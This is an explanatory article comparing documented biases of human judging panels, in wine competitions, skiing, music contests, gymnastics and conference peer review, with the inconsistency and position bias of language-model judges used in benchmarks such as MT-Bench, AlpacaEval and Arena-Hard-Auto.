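# What the biases of human judging panels predict about model-graded alignment benchmarks

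## What do judging panels and model-graded benchmarks have in common?

A judging panel is a group of human experts who mark work that has no answer key, such as a wine, a piano recital or a ski run. A fixed rule combines their marks into one result. A model-graded benchmark evaluates language models in a similar way. The model under test answers a fixed set of questions, and a second language model, called the model judge, scores each answer or picks the better of two.

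Researchers have studied human judging panels for decades and have documented many ways expert judges go wrong. Model judges came into wide use only in 2023, and many claims that a new training method improves chatbots now depend on their judgments. If the two kinds of judge make similar errors, the research on human panels should help predict which of those claims will hold up.

Developers can train a model to please a model judge much faster than skiers can learn what a human panel likes. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports training runs that finished within two hours on four graphics processors, and scoring the resulting model on a popular benchmark costs about $20, according to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Some teams use the judge's verdicts directly as training rewards, a practice that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream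 Utility* (2026) describes for medical and scientific question answering. Skiers get feedback much more slowly. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) covers the top competitions in one skiing discipline between 2013 and 2024, with a sample of 73 events. A quirk in a judge's taste that hardly matters at that pace can become a training target when developers can try again within two hours.

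### A panel at work

The discipline is freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform jumps and tricks down a long channel of snow. As Krumer and colleagues describe it, each judge scores the entire run with a single whole number from 0 to 100. The guidelines name five criteria (execution, difficulty, amplitude, variety and progression) but leave room for personal preference. The panel usually has six judges, each from a different country. The scoring rule drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest.

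In one competition, the judges gave the winner's first run 93, 93, 90, 94, 90 and 92. Dropping the highest and lowest marks, the 94 and one of the 90s, leaves an average of 92.00. The judges disagreed much more about the same skier's third run, with marks from 42 to 60. Under the same rule that run scored 56.75, while a plain average of all six marks would have been 54.83. The 42 still affected the score, because dropping it kept the next lowest mark in the average, but any other mark below the rest would have had the same effect.

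A judging panel has judges, a scale, instructions and a rule for combining marks. A model-graded benchmark has the same parts, but often only one judge. This is the default in the three benchmarks that researchers cite most, and it leaves no outlying judges' marks to discard.

### Three benchmarks, step by step

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that tests with an answer key, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, could hardly distinguish the chatbots people liked from the base models they were built on. Human votes could, but they were slow and expensive to collect, so the paper proposed using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge instead.

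MT-Bench, from the same work, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks both answers to each question out of 10, and the benchmark score is the average of all 160 marks. MT-Bench is the closest of the three to a ski panel because it scores each answer without comparing it to an opponent's.

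AlpacaEval works by comparison. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the steps:

1. The tested model answers 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo.
2. A baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answers the same instructions.
3. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, sees each pair of answers in random order and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is the better one.
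4. The average of those 805 probabilities, as a percentage, is the win rate.

A model compared with itself gets a 50% win rate by construction. The leaderboard also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 harder questions. Li and colleagues selected them from 200,000 that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo helped with the selection by rating questions for qualities such as specificity and required expertise, and it also judges the answers. For each question, it first writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with one from the baseline, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. It gives its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly for one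 answer to strongly for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in swapped positions the second time, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) varied these design choices one at a time with a single judge. The choice of baseline and the wording of the judge's instructions made the most difference. Replacing the filtered questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking, which is odd for a test of hard technical problems.

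All three remain in use in 2026, mostly in research on training methods. *ξ-DPO* (2026) calls AlpacaEval 2 (the version with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline) and MT-Bench widely used, and *AdaDPO* (2026) reports results on all three. Commercial testing has moved on to longer tasks and newer judges. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs GDPval-AA, a set of 220 professional tasks that produce files such as documents and spreadsheets. The judge chooses between two anonymous submissions. In June 2026 the firm replaced its single judge with a rotation, which now consists of one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Only one model judges each comparison, so the rotation does not work like a panel. The firm's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, is closer to a halfpipe panel, since three model judges mark every criterion and their marks are averaged,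 though without dropping any. The firm's version of HealthBench, with 5,000 health conversations, still has one judge, GPT-4.1.

### From wins to strength scores

Comparisons produce wins and losses, and a leaderboard needs one number per model. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a positive strength *s* and sets

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

Suppose model A wins 750 of 1,000 comparisons with the baseline, and model B wins 600. If the baseline's strength is set at 1, A has strength 3, because 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, and B has strength 1.5, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) = 0.60. The formula then predicts that A would beat B in 3/(3 + 1.5), or two thirds, of comparisons, even though the two were never compared directly.

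That prediction assumes that preferences between texts line up on a single scale, but Feuer and colleagues note that they need not. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths assigned to the three texts can fit those preferences.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same thing on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 400 points conventionally means odds of ten to one. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1866 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full is second with 1857. On the conventional scale, a nine-point lead means the leader should win about 51% of direct comparisons. The margin of error on each rating is about 25 points, so the order of the top two could easily be reversed.

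### Preference tuning, and why its authors report win rates

After its first and largest round of training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked preferred and the other rejected.

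Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a standard method for the second stage. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula and, unlike older methods, doesn't first train a separate model to predict human preferences. For each pair, the training software takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the preferred answer than it was before this stage began. It does the same for the rejected answer and subtracts, which gives a margin *m*. DPO treats β·m, where β is a scaling constant, as the gap in log strength between the two answers. The probability that the preferred answer wins is then 1/(1 + e^(−βm)), and each training step adjusts the model to raise that probability. At the start *m* is zero and the probability is 50%. As the margin grows, the same pair changes the model less and less, which is the weakness that Qu and colleagues set out to fix.

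Win rates are a natural way to report the results, since the training optimises preferences between pairs of answers and the benchmark measures them. They also change a lot with training. In Qu and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 17.7% after DPO and 21.1% after their own variant. The corresponding MT-Bench scores rose only slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6 to 6.9. Some MT-Bench gaps are too small to be meaningful, and *AdaDPO* does not count a difference between 8.03 and 8.01 as a win.

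Fine-tuning can raise a model-graded score much more than a score on a test with an answer key. Zheng and colleagues compared a raw 7-billion-parameter model with a version fine-tuned on about 3,000 selected conversations. The MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but the MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Their explanation was that a model quickly learns a style GPT-4 prefers from a small set of good conversations. This result can equally be taken as a reason to use model judges, because they detect something users care about that exams don't measure, or as a warning about what they detect.

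Win rates become a problem when researchers treat them as measures of more than preference. Feuer and colleagues found that papers reporting only or mainly these scores claim better reasoning, more accurate responses or less harm in their abstracts. A judge's overall preference might track all of those qualities, but nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula ensures that it does.

### Reliability and validity

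Measurement theory, which social scientists developed for testing people and concepts, distinguishes reliability, which is whether a procedure gives the same result when repeated, from validity, which is whether the score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Random error reduces reliability, and systematic error reduces validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to model judges and argues that researchers have put more work into reliability than validity.

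A judge can be very consistent and still be badly biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and had many of them judge the same pairs repeatedly, with each pair shown in both orders. Two judges in commercial use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had repeat reliability of at least 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about 62% of the time, although every answer appeared equally often in both positions. In the extreme case, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless for telling which answer is better.

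The usual evidence for validity is agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and found that GPT-4 agreed with them in 85% of the cases where neither side called a tie. The people agreed with each other in 81%. That result did a lot to win acceptance for model judges. Norman and colleagues object that raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench scores only about 0.48. Part of that drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. With two equally likely verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

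Chehbouni and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the human judgments may not be valid either. If those judgments are a poor standard, a model grader's agreement with them proves little, and the research on panels gives plenty of reason to doubt that expert marks are a good one.

### What to expect of a model judge

If model judges behave like panel members, five failings should turn up.

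| Failing | In a panel | What one would expect of a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | A judge gives the same wine a different mark at a second tasting | The verdict on the same answers changes from run to run |
| Order effects | A performer's mark depends on when they appear | The verdict changes when two answers swap places |
| Own-side favour | A judge marks compatriots higher | The judge favours its own answers, or those of its model family |
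| Reputation effects | A famous name raises the mark | An answer scores higher when the judge is told that a well-known model or expert wrote it |
| Differences in severity | One judge marks everybody lower than colleagues do | A change of judge shifts all scores up or down |

These biases don't affect all the benchmarks equally. MT-Bench's judge scores one conversation at a time, so answer order can't bias it, but a harsher judge lowers every score. When a judge compares two answers, its harshness applies to both and should largely cancel out. Reputation should matter little if the models' names are hidden, unless the judge can identify the models from their writing. AlpacaEval looks most exposed to own-side favour because GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and judges the comparisons. If it prefers its own prose, it would lower every other model's win rate, though presumably least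 for models that have learned to write like it.

Changing the judge can also change the order in which models rank, whereas a judge that was merely stricter would lower all the scores and keep the order the same. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged the original Arena-Hard-Auto, so Qu and colleagues rescored a set of publicly released models with GPT-4.1 instead. The model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 26.4%, higher than every preference-tuned version, including the DPO version at 16.3%. The pattern was the reverse on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

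## Would the same judge give the same verdict twice?

Changing the judge can reorder a leaderboard, as the rescoring with GPT-4.1 did. The same judge may also give the same work different marks. The standard test for this is a hidden replicate, in which the judge marks a piece of work again without being told it is a repeat. The test doesn't require a known correct mark, because it only compares the judge's two marks.

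### Three glasses from one bottle

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, reported such tests for each year from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 expert judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel tasted 30 wines served together, with three samples from the same bottle hidden among them. About 10% of the judges kept all three samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine awards ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked. Using an analysis of variance, which divides the spread in scores among its possible sources, Hodgson concluded that only about half of the panels had based their awards solely on the quality of the wine.

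Hodgson, who owns a small winery in northern California, took up the subject after his own wines won at some competitions and got nothing at others (Los Angeles Times, *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*). His next study, *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009), included 2,440 wines that had entered more than three of the competitions. Of these, 47% won a gold medal, and 84% of the gold winners received no award in at least one other competition.

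The 84% is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds, because a wine entered in four or more competitions has at least three other chances to fail. If each of three competitions independently turned down 46% of such wines, 84% would be turned down at least once. The stronger evidence is that winning gold at one competition did not change a wine's chance of winning gold at another, which is what we would see if medals were awarded at random.

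The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's contest called this conclusion "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected more specifically that a meaningful gold from a well-run contest looks random when Hodgson pools it with medals from badly run ones. Contest rules do differ a lot. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) reports that 90 points earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a silver at the International Wine Challenge in Britain, so two contests could give a wine the same score and still award it different medals. This is a fair criticism of the 2009 study, but it doesn't apply to the 2008 one, where the same judges scored the same bottle under the same rules.

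Later results are somewhat more favorable to the judges. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examined four tastings and found that judges rated replicates more alike than chance would explain. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds came within two ranks. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analysed the ratings that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly with their colleagues', but about 10% of the judges did no better than random ratings would.

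Some of the inconsistency may also come from the tasting conditions. Temperature, exposure to air and the taste of the previous wine can all make a second sample seem different, as Bodington (2023) notes in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*. A model judge gets exactly the same text each time, so such differences can't explain its inconsistency.

### Two committees for the same paper

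NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has twice run a similar test on whole panels. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees had different members, so the results combine disagreement between reviewers with each reviewer's own inconsistency. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second and compares the two.

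| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers analysed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The 2021 total includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after the first reviews, and these count as agreements. The committees had about a third fewer disagreements than random decisions would produce, but a rerun would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed even less on which papers deserved talks or special attention. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

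Rejections look more consistent. In 2021, the second committee accepted only 14.9% of the papers the first had rejected, if withdrawn papers count as rejected. But most rejections would have matched by chance, because each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of its papers. Cortes and Lawrence have better evidence that reviewers, like Hodgson's tasters, recognise weak work more easily than strong work. Seven years after the 2014 conference, reviewers' scores correlated with citations among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, but not among the accepted ones.

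They also estimated that, after adjusting for each reviewer's harshness, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In a simulation with that much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, two committees agreed on about 63% of accepted papers. The real committees agreed on about half, a difference within the margin of error for such a small sample.

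### Fifty runs of the same comparison

Hidden replicates are easy to arrange for a model judge, because a model given the same prompt in a new session has no memory of the last one. The main problem is caching, where the system returns a stored answer to a repeated prompt and makes the judge look perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues turned caching off for their repeat tests.

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. The test had 29 questions in ten categories, including coding, writing and ethics. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so choosing between them was harder than on many benchmark questions.

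For each question, the flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge prefers answer A 43 times and answer B 7 times, its flip rate is 14%. The average across all questions and both judges was 13.6%. The rate can go above 50% because a judge may also declare a tie, and on one reasoning question it reached 56%.

Most questions had flip rates well below the average. The median flip rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three questions in ten never flipped. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions (28%).

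The judge's most common verdict may be wrong. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the two answers from run to run, so the flip rate includes any effect of order. A judge that always chose the first answer would have a flip rate close to 50%, even though it was completely predictable.

Yagubyan turns the average into a "noise budget". On a benchmark with 100 questions and one verdict per question, about 13.6 verdicts would differ from the judge's usual ones. The score would move by much less than 13.6 points, because some flips help a model and others hurt it. If flips on different questions are independent, rates like Yagubyan's would typically shift the number of wins by about three in either direction. On AlpacaEval's 805 questions, the win rate would typically shift by about one percentage point, which is enough to erase a one-point lead but not a 20-point one.

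### Turning the randomness off

Some of this noise comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Yagubyan's main test used the default of 1.0. At zero, the model is supposed to pick the most likely word every time. The average flip rate at that setting fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%.

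*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested the same thing on full benchmarks, running each judge ten times at temperature zero with the model version fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Among comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the flip rate was about 40%. Ayyagari suspects the flips come from small rounding differences that arise when a provider's computers process many requests together, but did not test for the cause.

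Some judges are far more consistent than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5% to 10%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the leading models were the same in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs of the same judge.

Even with Gemini, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be meaningful. Ayyagari attributes this mostly to the limited number of questions on each benchmark, so a perfectly repeatable judge would have the same problem.

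Consistency also depends on the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran several open models three times each on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reported much steadier results when newer models rescored 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays at temperature zero. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 against itself, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Some model judges are therefore less randomly inconsistent than Hodgson's study would lead us to expect, but developers can't assume this without testing the judge they use.

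### What averaging can do

Competition organisers can find unreliable judges by having them mark the same entry more than once, and can reduce the remaining noise by averaging several marks. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores from 571 tasters over 15 years, with duplicates hidden among the wines. Combining three tasters' scores made the results more consistent for red wines, but the benefit for whites was less clear. Developers can also average repeated marks from a single model judge.

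If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging *k* scores divides the margin of error by the square root of *k*. Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately out of 10, and a single score had a margin of about 1.2 points either way. Averaging four scores would cut that to 0.6, and it would take 36 to reach 0.2. The average gap between the two competing answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

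For verdicts, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote. Suppose each verdict has an independent 0.136 chance of departing from the judge's usual one. A majority of three goes wrong if exactly two verdicts depart or if all three do:

3 × 0.136² × 0.864 + 0.136³ = 0.048 + 0.003 ≈ 0.05.

Three votes should therefore cut the error rate from 13.6% to about 5%. Yagubyan measured about 10% with three votes and reached 5% only with 11.

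The calculation fails because it gives every question the same flip rate. Yagubyan divided the questions into 14 easy ones, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, and 15 hard ones, with an average of 23.6%. On an easy question, three votes reduce the error to about 0.2%, but it was already low. On a hard question, they reduce it only to about 14%, and on a question with a flip rate of 46%, only to 44%.

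| Votes per question | Error if every question had a 13.6% flip rate | Error with separate rates for easy and hard questions | Error Yagubyan measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% | about 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 7.4% | about 10% |
| 11 | 0.2% | 1.4% | about 5% |

One stray verdict is a sign of a hard question, so a second stray verdict is more likely. With Yagubyan's two groups, the chance of a second one rises from 13.6% to about 21%. The real increase is larger, because flip rates also vary within each group.

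Yagubyan says that the 28% of questions with flip rates above 20% need 15 or more votes, but that figure comes from a larger group of 15 hard questions, about half of the test. On those, a majority of 15 votes matched the judge's usual verdict 90% of the time, and even a majority of 50 matched it less than 95% of the time. Yagubyan recommends collecting five to ten votes on every question to find the unstable ones, then 20 to 50 on those. That makes more sense than a fixed number of votes, since most of the extra votes on easy questions would be wasted.

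### Errors that come back every time

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures errors against labelled correct answers rather than, as above, against the judge's own usual verdict. It uses LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 would mean that a judge wrong once on a question is wrong every time. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For judges from the Chinese company MiniMax, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which is still high enough that voting would help much less than if the errors were independent.

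Voting can even make a judge less accurate, because it pushes the result towards the judge's usual verdict whether or not that verdict is right. For example, if an irrelevant feature makes a judge favour the worse of two answers, so that it picks the better one only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent votes picks the better answer 35% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25%.

Some current judges have this problem when compared with people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts a judge needed to favour the same system as human voters, across 23 pairs of systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. On eight of those pairs, more than 25 human votes were needed. But Claude Opus 5.5 never settled on the human choice for eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna never did for 16, at any number of verdicts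 tested. On those pairs, the judge's verdicts either tended to favour the other system or were split almost evenly.

Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree with each other and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are unavoidable, some inconsistency may be preferable, because it could keep a particular type of paper from being rejected every time. Hidden replicates wouldn't reveal the committees' error. They also wouldn't reveal the bias of the two judges that Norman and colleagues found to be repeatable but partial to one position, as long as the answers stayed in the same order.

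## Does the order of presentation change who wins?

Researchers can easily test a model judge for a position preference by having it compare the same two answers again in swapped positions. They can't have a pianist play the same final both first and last, so to test human panels they rely on contests that draw lots for the running order. A fair draw makes the contest a natural experiment, because early and late performers are equally good on average. If late performers still rank higher year after year, the order must be the cause.

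The draw doesn't show whether the judges or the performers cause the difference. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) points out that later contestants may have watched their rivals and may try harder. If so, the later contestants would deserve their higher marks.

### Contests where it helps to go late

The finals of the Queen Elisabeth Competition, a prestigious Belgian contest for violinists and pianists, last a week. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that musicians who played on the first day were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was strongest for pianists. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, analysed the contests from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians did better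 when they played later in the week and when they played later on a given day.

Contestants have to play a newly commissioned work, and part of the cause may be that the jury comes to like it more as they hear it again. Flôres and Ginsburgh therefore suggested having someone play the piece to the jury once or twice beforehand, according to *Performance Order and Repertoire in Competitions*, a musician's summary of their study.

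Another possible cause is that judges remember recent performances better. *Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) tested this on the Eurovision Song Contest, where judges sometimes gave marks after each song and sometimes only after the last one. Memory should matter much more when judges wait until the end, but marks rose with position under both systems. They also rose in World and European figure skating championships, where judges mark each skater immediately.

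Antipov and Pokryshevskaya studied New Wave, a contest for young pop singers in which judges hold up a score card right after each song. Across 576 performances between 2005 and 2016, going last instead of first raised a singer's ranking by about 19 points on a 100-point scale, or nearly three places in an average field of 16. Order still explained less than 4% of the variation in rankings. In the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, the evidence for an order effect was weaker, and expert juries were not reliably less affected than the public.

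Judges may also have a sensible reason to give early performers lower marks. The first of 20 performers has a one in 20 chance of being the best, so a judge who gives that performer the top mark may have no higher mark left for a better one. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (2020) notes that a ceiling on marks, such as the 10.0 for execution in gymnastics, makes this problem worse.

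### Cakes, gymnasts and landscapes

Going late isn't always an advantage. In the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off*, judges taste the contestants' dishes without knowing who made them. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted but not the last. The same was true in other English-language versions of the show.

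The results for gymnastics are mixed. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, found that the previous gymnast's performance did not affect the next score, but that scores rose over the course of the competition. The 2020 study looked for the same rise at the 2013 World Championships. Later gymnasts got higher execution marks, but the effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for the difficulty of their routines.

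Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021), in *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, argue that coaches could still influence the starting order in the qualifying rounds that produced these earlier results. They used only finals in which the organisers had drawn lots for the order, which gave them 1,434 routines from 18 championships. Women gained 0.01 to 0.03 execution points for each place later in the order, and men gained nothing. Neither men's nor women's scores depended on the previous gymnast's score.

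Such small amounts can decide a medal. In the balance beam final at the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor and Aly Raisman tied, and Raisman won the bronze because her execution score was higher. Ponor had performed second and Raisman last. Joustra and colleagues suggest that judges have more room for subjective opinion in women's gymnastics, where they also mark artistry, but they can't rule out that later gymnasts simply performed better.

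In *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) had students rank the same eight landscape pictures twice, shown in a different order each time. Because the items were pictures, changes in a contestant's effort couldn't explain a change in rank. The two rounds were 40 minutes apart in two experiments and five weeks apart in a third. The new order affected the group result to different degrees under several voting rules, including ones that discard extreme marks. However, no group saw the same order twice, so some of the changes could be the ordinary inconsistency that hidden replicates reveal.

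Order effects are common among human judges, but their direction depends on the contest. This research predicts that a model judge will have a position bias, but not which position will benefit. Even that prediction is tentative, because some of the proposed causes don't apply to models. A model judge reads both answers before giving its verdict, so it doesn't need to hold back marks as a contest judge might for later performers.

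### Two answers in one prompt

The prediction was right for early model judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in all the judges they tested, and most of them preferred the answer shown first.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest early study of the problem, with 15 judges and over 150,000 evaluations. The judges compared answers from about 40 models on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its consistency was the share of pairs for which it preferred the same answer both times.

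GPT-4 was consistent on 82% of the MT-Bench pairs. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard-Auto, was consistent on 75%. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on 57% of pairs on MT-Bench and 23% on DevBench. When the researchers gave the judges some prompts three times in the same order, most judges nearly always repeated their verdicts, so random variation can't explain most of the reversals.

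The direction of the bias varied as much among models as it does among contests. GPT-4o favoured the first answer on both benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. Length made little difference to consistency.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were least consistent when the two answers were close in quality. Their method produces part of this result. They measured the quality gap by how often the judge preferred one model's answers to the other's, and they counted a reversed verdict as a tie, so more reversals make the measured gap smaller, whatever the true gap is. The finding is still plausible, because a small bias can change the verdict more easily when the answers are close in quality.

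Newer judges still differ widely in how much order affects their choices. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three of them on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Even a judge that scores one answer at a time may be sensitive to the order of the options in its scoring guide. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed option order with scores balanced across different orders. The top-ranked answer differed between the two for 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study. MT-Bench's single-answer format therefore avoids effects from the order of the answers, but may not avoid effects from the order of the scoring options.

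### Why two studies of the same judges disagree

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much position bias remains. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using three benchmarks and one prompt template. To measure position bias on MT-Bench, they showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. Bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, reported a bias of at most 0.04 for five judges and called it negligible.

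Norman and colleagues tested all five of Soumik's judges, so a different choice of judges can't explain the gap. The difference in scale can't explain it either, because putting the results on the same scale widens the gap. Soumik subtracted the second position's share of wins from the first's, which gives a number twice as large as Norman and colleagues' when there are no ties.

| Judge | Position bias in Norman and colleagues | The same bias on Soumik's scale | Ties in Soumik's MT-Bench test: one order, then both |
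|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.004 | 3%, 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 24%, 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.090 | 4%, 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.114 | 4%, 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.250 | 4%, 13% |

The most likely explanation is the test material. Soumik measured position bias with 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judge call a tie. A judge can easily notice that two texts are the same, and Zheng and colleagues' judges always called a tie on identical answers despite their strong position bias on other pairs. Soumik's result shows that the judges rarely choose between identical texts by position, but not what they do with two different answers of similar quality, which is what a benchmark gives them.

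Soumik's own results suggest that order still matters on MT-Bench. In one test, each judge compared the answers in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points (last column of the table), although some of the increase is probably random variation between runs. Soumik distinguishes position bias, which favours one side overall, from position sensitivity, which is any change of verdict when the order changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no net bias in either study, but its share of ties rose by 11 points, presumably because its reversals favoured the first position about as often as the second.

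Settings may also have contributed. Norman and colleagues limited or switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make the judges comparable. They had predicted that three newer reasoning models would all have a bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because they had suppressed the reasoning, this is weak evidence about whether reasoning reduces the bias.

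Their measure can give a fair judge a bias score if the judge calls ties. A fair judge that called a tie on 20% of pairs would choose each position 40% of the time and score 0.10. Ties may have affected the score of 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position wins once, so without ties, only reversals can move the first position's share away from 50%. A score of 0.192 would then require reversals on at least 38% of pairs, but Qwen 3 8B reversed its verdict on only 19%. Ties could account for the difference. The scores for Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shares of 69% and 62% that follow from them, may therefore be too high.

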